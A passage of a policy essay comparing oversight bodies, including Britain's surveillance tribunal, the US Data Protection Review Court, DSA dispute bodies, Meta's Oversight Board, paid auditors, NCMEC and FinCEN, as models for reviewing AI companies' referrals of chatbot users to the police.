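When claimants did have some evidence, the tribunal's proceedings revealed important facts. In February 2015 it ruled that the rules under which GCHQ obtained material intercepted by US intelligence had been unlawful until the case made enough of them public. In June it found that GCHQ had mishandled the communications of two human rights organisations. It named one as an Egyptian group, but wrote nine days later to say it had meant Amnesty International, which had needed Snowden's documents to bring its case.

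One successful complaint can also lead to others. Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, who make documentaries in Northern Ireland, complained in 2019 about police surveillance of journalists. As details emerged, more people came forward. The tribunal had nine cases against the Northern Ireland police in 2022, 16 in 2023 and 33 in part of 2024, according to The Irish News' *Snoop figures treble in three years* (2024). The police may have behaved no worse in 2024 than in 2022, but more people had a reason to complain. McCaffrey and Birney won in December 2024. After the BBC made enquiries about its former correspondent Vincent Kearney, MI5 admitted in 2025 that it had unlawfully obtained his phone data in 2006 and 2009.

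The tribunal cannot order a public body to pay a complainant's legal costs, even if that body has persistently breached the tribunal's orders. The judges in McCaffrey's case thought there was a good argument for changing this. The tribunal also has no power over a private company's decision to call the police, so someone in Britain in the same position as the San Francisco man could not use it to complain about Anthropic.

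### One complaint in 28 months

The United States created a comparable system in 2022, mainly to satisfy the EU. Two years earlier the Court of Justice had struck down an agreement on sending personal data across the Atlantic, partly because Europeans could not complain to an independent body about American surveillance. President Biden responded with an executive order that set up a two-stage review, and the EU approved a new agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

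A complaint goes first to the person's national data protection authority, which verifies it. It then passes in encrypted form through the European Data Protection Board to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the US Director of National Intelligence (EDPB, 2026). The officer investigates, and the complainant then has 60 days to ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the case.

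According to the US Department of Justice's *DPRC Resources*, three judges then take the case and choose a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who argues for the complainant's interests but is not the complainant's lawyer. The advocate can send the complainant written questions, but only after officials have checked with the intelligence agencies that the questions reveal nothing secret. The judges can order a remedy, and their decision is binding.

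Whatever the decision, the complainant gets the same message, that the review either found no violation or ended in an order to correct one. The message neither confirms nor denies that any surveillance took place. However, the complainant may later learn more, because at least every five years the Commerce Department must ask the intelligence agencies whether information about a complaint is still classified, and tell the complainant if it no longer is.

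Hardly anyone has used the complaint system. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2025) reported in November that the officer had received one qualifying complaint since July 2023 and was still working on it. According to ODNI, where the officer works, the complaint arrived in 2024, so it had been pending for more than ten months. The court therefore could not have heard any appeals from members of the public as of late 2025. By mid-November 2026, the board's *Events and Press* page still listed no review of the system.

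The figure excludes an unknown number of complaints that failed to qualify. Even so, it is far smaller than the hundreds the British tribunal receives each year, although neither system requires complainants to prove that anyone spied on them. Europeans have little reason to suspect any particular act of surveillance by a foreign agency, and they have little reason to complain when everyone gets the same reply.

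The European litigation is mostly about whether the US Data Protection Review Court is independent. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's approval of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. He objected that the attorney general appoints the review court's judges and that the court rests on an executive order instead of a statute. He also argued that American agencies collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent body. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It found enough safeguards, including limits on when judges can be removed, and noted that the Commission must keep monitoring the American system and can withdraw its approval, according to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*. Lawfare suggested that the result might reflect the weakness of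 Latombe's arguments more than the strength of the agreement.

Latombe appealed on four grounds, the first two of which concern the review court's independence and legal basis (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). By then the European Data Protection Board had asked the Commission to look at the framework again because of the US Supreme Court's June ruling on presidential dismissals. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose lawsuits brought down both earlier agreements, was preparing another lawsuit.

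Officials on both sides told Duball that the Supreme Court's ruling does not threaten the framework. The Commission's representative said it mainly concerns the rules for companies, not government access to data. That may be right, but the review court's independence has always depended on an order that a president could revoke. Even a fully independent court would not help a European whom an AI company had referred to the FBI, because the system covers only signals intelligence, which does not include a company volunteering a conversation.

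### What happens when people know

Social media users whose posts are removed are in a much better position than AI users whose data is disclosed, because they can usually see that the post is gone. The Digital Services Act also requires the platform to give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. Since 2024, users have been able to take disputes to certified out-of-court bodies, and there are now nine in eight EU countries. Users generally pay nothing and platforms cover the costs. The bodies' decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage in good faith.

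The largest is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which was founded with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when it received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, and it made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. Its results after reviewing the material varied by type of dispute:

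| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the material | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left a post up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Overall, the centre overruled platforms in 59% of the cases where it saw the material. This shows that many disputed decisions are hard to defend, but it does not mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong, because people tend to dispute the decisions that look worst.

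In the other 7,378 decisions, or 72% of the total, the platform sent no material and the centre found for the user by default. Users won 88% of all decisions when these are included, but a default win means only that nobody outside the platform could check what it had done, and it does not oblige the platform to restore anything. Defaults seem to have become more common since the centre's first report, which covered the period to August 2025. RTÉ's account of that report implies that about half of all decisions were defaults. The most likely explanation for the increase is that the centre began taking disputes over suspended accounts in mid-2025.

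Disputes over account suspensions are the closest parallel to a chatbot company's bans. In these cases the centre asks the platform for the last post that broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, or they send only the user's profile description. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. A reviewer of AI companies would face the same problem if a company had not kept the conversation or could decide for itself whether to hand it over.

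Other bodies report similar difficulties. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues found that User Rights, a Berlin body, had decided 66% of its cases about restricted content without the information it needed. They also found that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended nearly 90% of the time, and Meta about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but that interest does not easily explain the gap between two companies under the same law.

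Disputes about posts that platforms left up are the nearest equivalent to complaints about missed referrals. The centre reviewed 183 of these disputes under the platforms' rules on violence and crime, and overruled the platform in 138. Campaign groups and ordinary users could bring these cases because they could see the posts. Only the user and the company can see a private chat, so a complaint that the company should have reported someone will normally come only after an attack, as the lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge did.

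Chatbot users could not challenge a police referral before these bodies even if they knew about it, because the decisions open to dispute include removing content and suspending accounts but not reporting someone to the police.

### Would notice warn dangerous people?

The obvious objection to telling users about referrals is that some users are dangerous. If OpenAI had notified the Florida man with three guns when it reported him, he might have gone to his ex-girlfriend's gym before the police reached him. Other users might delete evidence or flee. I see no good answer to this if notice has to be immediate.

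The objection that notice would alert a suspect is much weaker if the notice is delayed. The police often reveal the referral when they visit the person, and after that there is usually little left to hide. If they decide to watch the person instead, the notice can wait. Under a rule like Germany's, the company or the police would have to ask an independent person for more time after a fixed period and give a reason. The rule would matter most to people the police never visited, who currently have no way to learn that an agency holds their conversations.

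Notice would still have some drawbacks. Users could compare messages and work out what gets them reported, although a notice could give the date, the agency and the material sent without revealing how the software found it. Someone who had threatened the company's staff might also become angrier if he learned that they had reported him, so Anthropic would have good reason to want a longer delay in such a case.

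When notice must be delayed for years, a reviewer could examine the referral confidentially on the user's behalf. The reviewer could have the power to demand files, as Britain's tribunal does, and provide an advocate for the absent user, as the American court does. But the review should start automatically, because the American court relies on complaints and has had almost no work. OpenAI makes few enough referrals that a small staff could handle the reviews even if every notice were delayed.

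Confidential review is still a poor substitute for hearing from the user. An advocate can check whether the company followed its threshold for disclosure and sent the police the whole conversation, but cannot ask the user whether an alarming message was a song lyric or part of a novel, which the user could often answer in a minute.

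## Boards and auditors that companies pay for

Neither Britain's tribunal nor the American review court can examine a private company's decision to call the police. A company can, however, choose to appoint and pay an outside reviewer. The obvious danger is capture, in which reviewers come to serve the interests of the company they are supposed to check.

Whether a company pays its board or auditor matters less than whether it can cut off the money, decide what the reviewer sees, or hire someone more agreeable next time. Payment alone doesn't prove that the company controls the reviewer, since states pay the judges who rule against them.

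### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known reviewer of this kind is the Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*, Mark Zuckerberg said he created it because the company should not decide so many questions of speech and safety alone.

Meta's Oversight Board has taken cases since October 2020 and has 21 members, mostly lawyers, academics and journalists. Facebook, as Meta was then called, chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members with them. The board now selects new members, and its trustees appoint them for three-year terms. Meta excludes its current and former employees and the spouses of current employees, but it cannot dismiss members.

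Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back what it has already paid in. It committed $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

Nearly all cases before Meta's Oversight Board start with a user who has complained to Meta and lost, either to get a post restored or to have someone else's taken down. The board chooses a few of these appeals to decide, and Meta can also refer cases. Under the board's charter, Meta must follow its rulings on whether a post stays up. Meta can reject the board's wider recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

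Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings, but *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, points out that they "technically bind no one", because Meta created the board voluntarily and no law backs it. The board says Meta has kept its promise so far.

### Sixty-five decisions a year

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* records 558,235 appeals, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. If only one appeal in twenty was justified, about 28,000 users had a good case, and the board decided at most 65 of their cases.

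Most mistakes are corrected outside these boards, if they are corrected at all. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites European Commission figures showing that EU users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. A board that decides 65 cases is better suited to finding bad rules than to correcting individual mistakes.

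In 31 of the 65 cases, Meta reversed its original decision after the Oversight Board selected the case, and the board wrote only a short summary. The annual report gives no overall overturn rate, but those 31 cases alone make it at least nearly half. In 2021 the board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases. Neither figure measures Meta's overall error rate, because the board looks for doubtful decisions. The 31 reversals do suggest that Meta would reverse many bad decisions if someone senior reviewed them.

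The board also tracks what Meta does with its recommendations. This was the position in August 2025:

| What happened to the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published evidence shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it or already did, without published evidence | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying whether it was feasible | 46 |
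| Meta left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 |

The annual report's headline figure of 74% covers roughly the first four rows. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its review of its first five years, claims that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. The table doesn't support that, because published evidence shows full or partial implementation of about a third, and the other cases counted in the figure depend on Meta's word or on work it hasn't finished.

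Nobody independent of both Meta and the board seems to have checked the list item by item. The board's own data team has measured some effects. After Meta relaxed a near-automatic ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed" (martyr) about people it lists as dangerous, the team found that the daily number of posts with the word and over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The team compared two periods without a control group, so events in the Middle East could explain some of the rise.

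Meta has paid the Oversight Board more than $280 million for a little over 200 published decisions, or about $1.4 million each, although the money also paid for policy work. At 65 decisions a year, a board like this would need about twelve years to review one year of OpenAI's referrals, so it could review a sample, or the rules, but not every case.

### Threats, police requests and banned accounts

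Some of the Oversight Board's work is close to the problem of referrals. Meta had removed a music clip from Instagram at the request of London's Metropolitan Police, and the board overturned the removal in *UK Drill Music* (2022). It worried that such informal requests could amplify bias. Besides information from Meta, the board drew on a freedom of information request to the police, which showed that they had asked platforms to review or remove hundreds of pieces of music in a year, all of them drill.

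Partly because of cases like this, Meta now tells users when it removes their posts at a government's request, and names the government body unless the law forbids it. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that the notification rate for posts restricted under local law is approaching 100%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises users notice of a referral, so on this point a company-funded board has obtained more for users than AI companies have offered unprompted.

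The board has also spent years distinguishing real threats from rhetoric. It decided that a slogan posted by Iranian protesters, which can be translated as "death to Khamenei", meant something closer to "down with Khamenei", and Meta changed its enforcement to match. In a Peruvian case, by contrast, it pressed Meta to get better at recognising veiled threats. Staff who review chatbot conversations have to make the same distinction with less evidence, because a private chat has no audience whose reactions might show how people understood the words.

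In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on an account ban. The account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted a journalist's face under a bullseye. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for reviewing the threats only after the journalist had complained to people she knew inside the company. Meta had not told the police, and explained that she had already done so by the time its staff reviewed the posts.

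Meta chose this case, which concerned an account holder whose threats hardly anybody would defend, and the board heard nothing from him. Users cannot appeal to the board about a ban, although more than 750 people sent in comments, many complaining that Meta had closed their own accounts unfairly. The board used the case to urge platforms to publish how many banned accounts they also refer to the police, and for which violations. Because the case was a pilot, the board made no formal recommendations, so Meta doesn't have to respond.

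### What the board was not told

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for its information. Before ruling in 2021 on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, it asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The same year, a whistleblower's documents revealed the extent of "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal, which left some harmful posts up for days. The board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". MI5's inspectors had much the same experience, although unlike the board they had a legal power to demand documents.

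Once the board knew about cross-check, it made 32 recommendations and obtained real changes. Meta reported resolving most cases in the queue 96% faster in the first half of 2023 than in the previous six months. In the 2026 threats case, Meta answered all the board's questions. But the board writes that it never gets as much access as it would like. The board has also asked Meta to publish the data it uses to measure how accurately it enforces its rules on violent threats, and Meta has not done so.

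### Meta changes course

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hate speech. Meta had sometimes asked its Oversight Board for advice on major policy changes, but it did not consult the board on these, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

In its first public response, the board welcomed Meta's plan to revise fact-checking. By April it was complaining that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. The board issued 17 recommendations and required Meta to remove some posts containing racist slurs. Meta welcomed the rulings that kept content up. It did not comment on the others, according to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight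 Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*.

Meta's Oversight Board can rule on a post under the existing rules, but Meta writes those rules. An AI company with a similar board could therefore obey every ruling on individual referrals and still change its referral threshold without asking anyone.

Funding has since become a problem too. Meta cut the board's funding in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years and warned members that it might stop paying after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. It was also referring fewer cases. In May the board's co-chair announced that Meta would top up the trust to keep the board going through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*), but the amount is undisclosed (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight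 Board running*). The irrevocable trust protects members from punishment for last year's decisions, but not from worry about the next round of funding.

The board would like other customers, and in autumn 2025 it started talks with Meta about working for AI companies, some of which had privately shown interest. Meta has to agree to change the board's legal documents, and by April 2026 it had not done so. Members have meanwhile published work that in effect advertises the board. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, drew lessons from the board for the oversight of AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, by members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, called for independent overseers, outside standards and published decisions. In October the board addressed an open letter to AI companies, the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent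 Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

Having several funders would make the Oversight Board less dependent on Meta, but it would also give the board a reason to seem reasonable to companies that can choose whether to hire it. So far it has been willing to criticize AI companies. In July it published research on models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and concluded that they reinforce political censorship (MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026)).

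### The assessors who passed Facebook

Paid auditors have a longer record than paid boards, and one serious failure concerned the disclosure of user data. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users that their information was private and then repeatedly sharing it. Under the settlement, which became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval.

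In 2014 an app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected data about people who took a personality quiz and about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015. PwC nevertheless found in its next assessment, covering February 2015 to February 2017, that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". The data sharing became a public scandal in March 2018.

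PwC may never have been told, but this is hard to know because the public copy of its assessment is heavily redacted. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that the problem was partly the task itself. The order required an "assessment", and an assessor could satisfy it by checking management's own statements about its controls. An assessor might accurately confirm that a control exists without ever asking whether apps are improperly taking the data.

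The FTC seems to have agreed. Its new order, announced in 2019 along with a $5 billion penalty, forbids the assessor to "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management" and requires independent sampling and testing. The order also bars Facebook from misleading the assessor and allows the commission to remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public.

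Facebook paid for both reviews, so the stricter terms probably explain some of the improvement. But a different firm did the second review, and after such a scandal any assessor would have been reluctant to pass Facebook easily.

Meta can still limit what some of its paid reviewers see. Under a settlement with the Justice Department over discrimination in housing ads, Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, currently the consultancy Guidehouse, and the department must consent to the choice. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Guidehouse receives aggregate figures from Meta every four months and recalculates Meta's results. It has no privileged access to the underlying data and runs no test ads, so it can catch arithmetic errors but has limited means of checking whether the figures are true.

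### The price of a bad report

An auditor who expects repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a little algebra shows how strong it can be. Suppose that a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by *q*, that *n* more audits are due, and that each brings a profit of *F*. If the auditor passes a client who should fail, the truth comes out with probability *r* and costs the auditor *L*. Leniency then pays whenever

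*q* × *n* × *F* > *r* × *L*

Suppose, hypothetically, that an auditor expects nine more audits from a client, each worth $1 million, and that an honest report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points. Honesty would then cost the auditor $2.7 million on average. If leniency were exposed only 2% of the time, exposure would have to cost more than $135 million to make leniency unprofitable. Few auditors would do this calculation. Most would more likely give a familiar client the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

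The best evidence that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment there in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, but independent retests found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

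The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It is also easier to remeasure smoke than to check a judgement about whether somebody is dangerous. But a second reviewer can reread the same conversation, and an AI company could pay into a fund that it doesn't control.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The duty applies to an AI company only for services that the European Commission has designated. Auditors must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, and their fee must not depend on the result. They reach a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion on each obligation. The platform then has a month to adopt a plan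 in response or explain why it won't follow the recommendations. It must later publish the report, but can withhold confidential parts.

The audits cover the Act's duty to tell the police about certain suspected crimes, so a private firm must already judge each year whether a platform makes the referrals the law requires. This is probably the closest existing model for auditing AI companies' referrals, although it is concerned with failures to report, because an unnecessary report to the police doesn't breach the duty.

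The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and several auditors found platforms in breach of some obligations. But some declined to reach a conclusion about matters that the Commission was already investigating, which were presumably among the most important. The Commission had opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta before any of these audits appeared, so the first round can't show whether auditors find problems that a regulator would miss.

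The rules also leave two old weaknesses in place. When the Act uses a vague word, such as "promptly" for reports to the police, the auditor may start from the platform's own benchmark. A firm can also audit the same platform for ten years in a row, so after the first audit it has nine more to lose, the same number as in the example above.

### Overruling the funder

Reviewers do sometimes rule against the companies that fund them. Meta's Oversight Board has overturned many of Meta's decisions, and the assessor under the new FTC order criticised Meta's privacy programme. Appeals Centre Europe, which the board's trust helped to found, has decided against platforms in most disputes where it saw the material. Defenders of company funding can also point out that public funding doesn't guarantee independence. Britain's home secretary sets the budget of the commissioner who inspects her department,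 and the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum after the president removed members.

These facts rule out the crude version of capture, in which the reviewer simply does as it is told. But restoring a drill music clip costs Meta almost nothing. The board has never made a ruling that would have cost Meta serious money or stopped a product, so nobody knows what would happen if it did. Its public criticism of Meta's January 2025 changes was brave, but it has not made Meta abandon them.

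### OpenAI's unnamed advisers

OpenAI has a less formal arrangement, in which outside mental health and behavioural experts now advise on difficult cases. In the letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary does not name these experts or say whether OpenAI pays them, how much of a conversation they see, or what happens when they disagree with the staff.

Such advice is probably useful, because psychologists who assess threats for a living should be better than content moderators at telling a fantasy from a plan. But OpenAI decides which cases count as difficult, so advisers can't discover that it wrongly closed a case it never showed them. They also can't tell the public that the company ignored their advice unless their contract allows it.

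Outsiders would most want to know about disagreements among a company's reviewers. *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) reports that some reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case argued for telling the police and others decided against it. A record of those arguments, open to somebody outside the company, would be more useful than knowing that unnamed experts were consulted. An article on Just Security complains that the decisions of OpenAI's internal safety committee are not public either, and that the committee did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, some from former employees.

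### Promises to Canada

On 4 March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to Sam Altman by video and announced commitments that he said OpenAI had made. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under its new standards and report any that qualified to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It would assess how Canadian specialists in privacy, mental health and policing could help find and review the most worrying cases among its Canadian users. It would also write a report on its systems for finding dangerous users and banned users who return, and Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine that report.

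The review of old cases was the most valuable promise, because it would have looked for missed referrals, which hardly any other form of oversight attempts. But it was also the one OpenAI did not clearly make. A spokesperson confirmed the talks and the stronger criteria but not the review. OpenAI had agreed only to assess how it could include the experts. BetaKit noted that much of the rest repeated O'Leary's letter from the week before.

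The easiest promise to check is the apology to Tumbler Ridge, which Altman made in April. The other promises are much harder to check, because the reported terms set no deadline and don't require anyone to publish the company's report or the institute's advice. Outsiders could be unable to tell whether OpenAI had kept any of them. The institute would also have examined a description that OpenAI had written, much as PwC examined what Facebook's management told it.

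Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University, thinks OpenAI's promises did harm. He argues that the company made them to avoid binding legislation, and that a government that accepts them makes self-regulation the norm. He calls the result "surveillance substitution", meaning that the company watches its users more closely while nobody regulates the company. He says this kind of capture begins with convenience rather than corruption. He also worries that people in distress will stop confiding in chatbots, which he says nobody has studied.

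His account of the incentives is convincing, but his prediction that promises would displace law is less certain now that the government has introduced Bill C-34. A law would not necessarily reduce surveillance, either. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a low mandatory threshold for reporting could harm privacy, and that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report their emails. Bélisle-Pipon proposes that Parliament set the threshold and that an independent body of professionals, accountable under public law, assess the flagged conversations.

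## Bodies that stand between companies and the police

The independent body that Bélisle-Pipon proposes would receive companies' reports, discard the weak ones, add information to the others and pass them on to the police. Several countries have similar bodies for reports of child abuse, money laundering or extremism. Governments set these up to help investigators rather than to protect the people reported, but their records show how well an outside body can sort such reports.

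### Twenty-one million reports

In the United States, companies report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. All but about 170,000 came from companies, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the total.

NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, looks for earlier reports about the same person, and labels images by the child's apparent age and by features such as violence. Its software then recognises those images when they turn up again. Repeats are common, since only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC then sends each report to a suitable police force, usually abroad. In 2025 it marked more than 53,000 reports, or about one in 400, as urgent.

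NCMEC cannot discard a report, because federal law requires it to make every one available to the police. The most it can do is label a report "informational" if the company supplied too little to act on or the image has already gone viral. In 2025 it applied that label about 4.5 million times and judged 18.8 million reports fit for police action. Those figures add up to more than the total of 21.3 million reports, presumably because some reports go to more than one country.

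AI companies send a growing number of reports to NCMEC. OpenAI made 126,597 in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It may report the same user or image several times, so the number of people involved is smaller. Even so, OpenAI makes roughly 300 reports to NCMEC for every referral about violence. The legal duty to report child sexual abuse material explains part of that gap, and software also finds a known image far more easily than a sincere threat.

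Amazon's reports show that a company can comply with the duty to report without giving the police anything they can act on. In 2025 its AI division sent more than a million reports of child sexual abuse material it had found while scanning data for training models. NCMEC told a US senator that none of them was actionable, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Amazon said the data came from third parties and that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 what to expect, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon also helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC criticised Amazon publicly despite these ties, which look like an opening for capture. It says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

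### Reports that look the same

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, draws on interviews with 66 people who send, process or investigate these reports. It found that the number of reports was only part of the problem. An officer may receive two reports, each about a user who uploaded one illegal image, and have no way to tell from them which will lead nowhere and which will lead to a man who is abusing a child. One investigation that began with a single image ended in five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

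A detective on one of the regional task forces may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. That leaves less than an hour for each, and finding out which force should handle a report can take several subpoenas. Officers therefore choose among reports, and many told the researchers that they start with names they recognise, such as registered sex offenders, or with people in positions of trust, such as teachers.

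Estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. This share doesn't measure accuracy, because the police never fully investigate many of the other reports, and a good report may help a child without an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led to a child's rescue or to contact with a child who was being blackmailed.

Companies make the sorting harder by leaving important fields blank. Because the law makes no exception for motive, many also report material that people share as a joke or in outrage, but they don't tick the box that marks a suspected meme. In a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, cited by the digital rights group EFF, 75% had shared the material without malicious intent. Companies seldom learn what became of their reports, so they have little basis for correcting mistakes. An employee of one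 company told the Stanford researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," and then asked whether that was right.

### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, photographed their small sons' infected genitals because medical staff had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs, and its reviewers agreed that they broke the rules. Google reported both men and closed their accounts. According to Gizmodo, the report on the San Francisco father went through the CyberTipline to the police, who obtained search warrants for his Google data. He learned of the investigation ten months after Google reported him.

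The police cleared both fathers. Google still rejected the San Francisco father's appeal, even though he sent the company the police's conclusion that no crime had occurred. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* cites the journalist who broke the story as later saying that neither father got his account back. According to her original New York Times article, the CyberTipline included both boys among more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, so two wrongful reports were counted as successes.

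These reports passed through a company's reviewers and a specialised body before anyone noticed the mistake. The photographs were new, so reviewers had no earlier judgement to match them against, and a photograph doesn't show why someone took it. The parents' messages to the doctor explained that. Users often explain themselves in chatbot conversations, so an intermediary that reads them would have a better chance of catching this kind of mistake, but only if the company sends the whole conversation.

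### Banks

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they have reason to suspect that a transaction above a fairly low limit involves crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

FinCEN mostly stores the reports and does not screen them one by one. Staff at 464 agencies can search its database directly. Law enforcement does most of the sorting later. Teams in all 94 federal court districts meet regularly to pick out the reports worth pursuing, according to the IRS, the US tax agency.

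The official figures show how often investigations involve bank filings, but not what share of the filings are useful. In 2025, 11.7% of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal branch opened began with a bank filing, and the FBI linked 38.8% of its active complex financial crime cases to such filings. A few thousand useful filings among 4.8 million could produce the same percentages.

Fewer figures measure the share of reports that investigators follow up. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, reported in 2018 that law enforcement had followed up a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports from the 19 banks it surveyed. The 4% figure is probably too low, because banks would like to file fewer reports and officers can use a report in the database without contacting the bank. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that EU investigators looked further into about 10%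 of reports.

FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank, partly for failing to report suspicious transactions. If a bank files a needless report, the law protects it from a lawsuit by the customer. Takáts's "crying wolf" model predicts over-reporting under these conditions, and the volume of reports is consistent with that prediction. The law also forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report, so a wrongly suspected customer can't correct it.

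A searchable database like this would be a poor model for chatbot conversations. Agencies searched the bank data almost 64 million times in 2025, mostly through automated systems, and customers stay in the data even if their payments turn out to be innocent. Conversations about illness or marriage reveal more than payments do, and each referral would add to what hundreds of agencies could search.

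### Germany's reporting duty

From February 2022, a German law required large social networks to report posts to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) if they had removed them after a complaint and the posts appeared to be serious crimes, such as death threats or incitement to hatred. The networks also had to hand over the poster's IP address. A special unit at the BKA would check whether the post was criminal, try to identify the poster and pass the case to the responsible state. The BKA expected about 250,000 reports a year.

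The law required the network to tell the user about the report after four weeks unless the BKA objected, a protection that American reporting systems lack.

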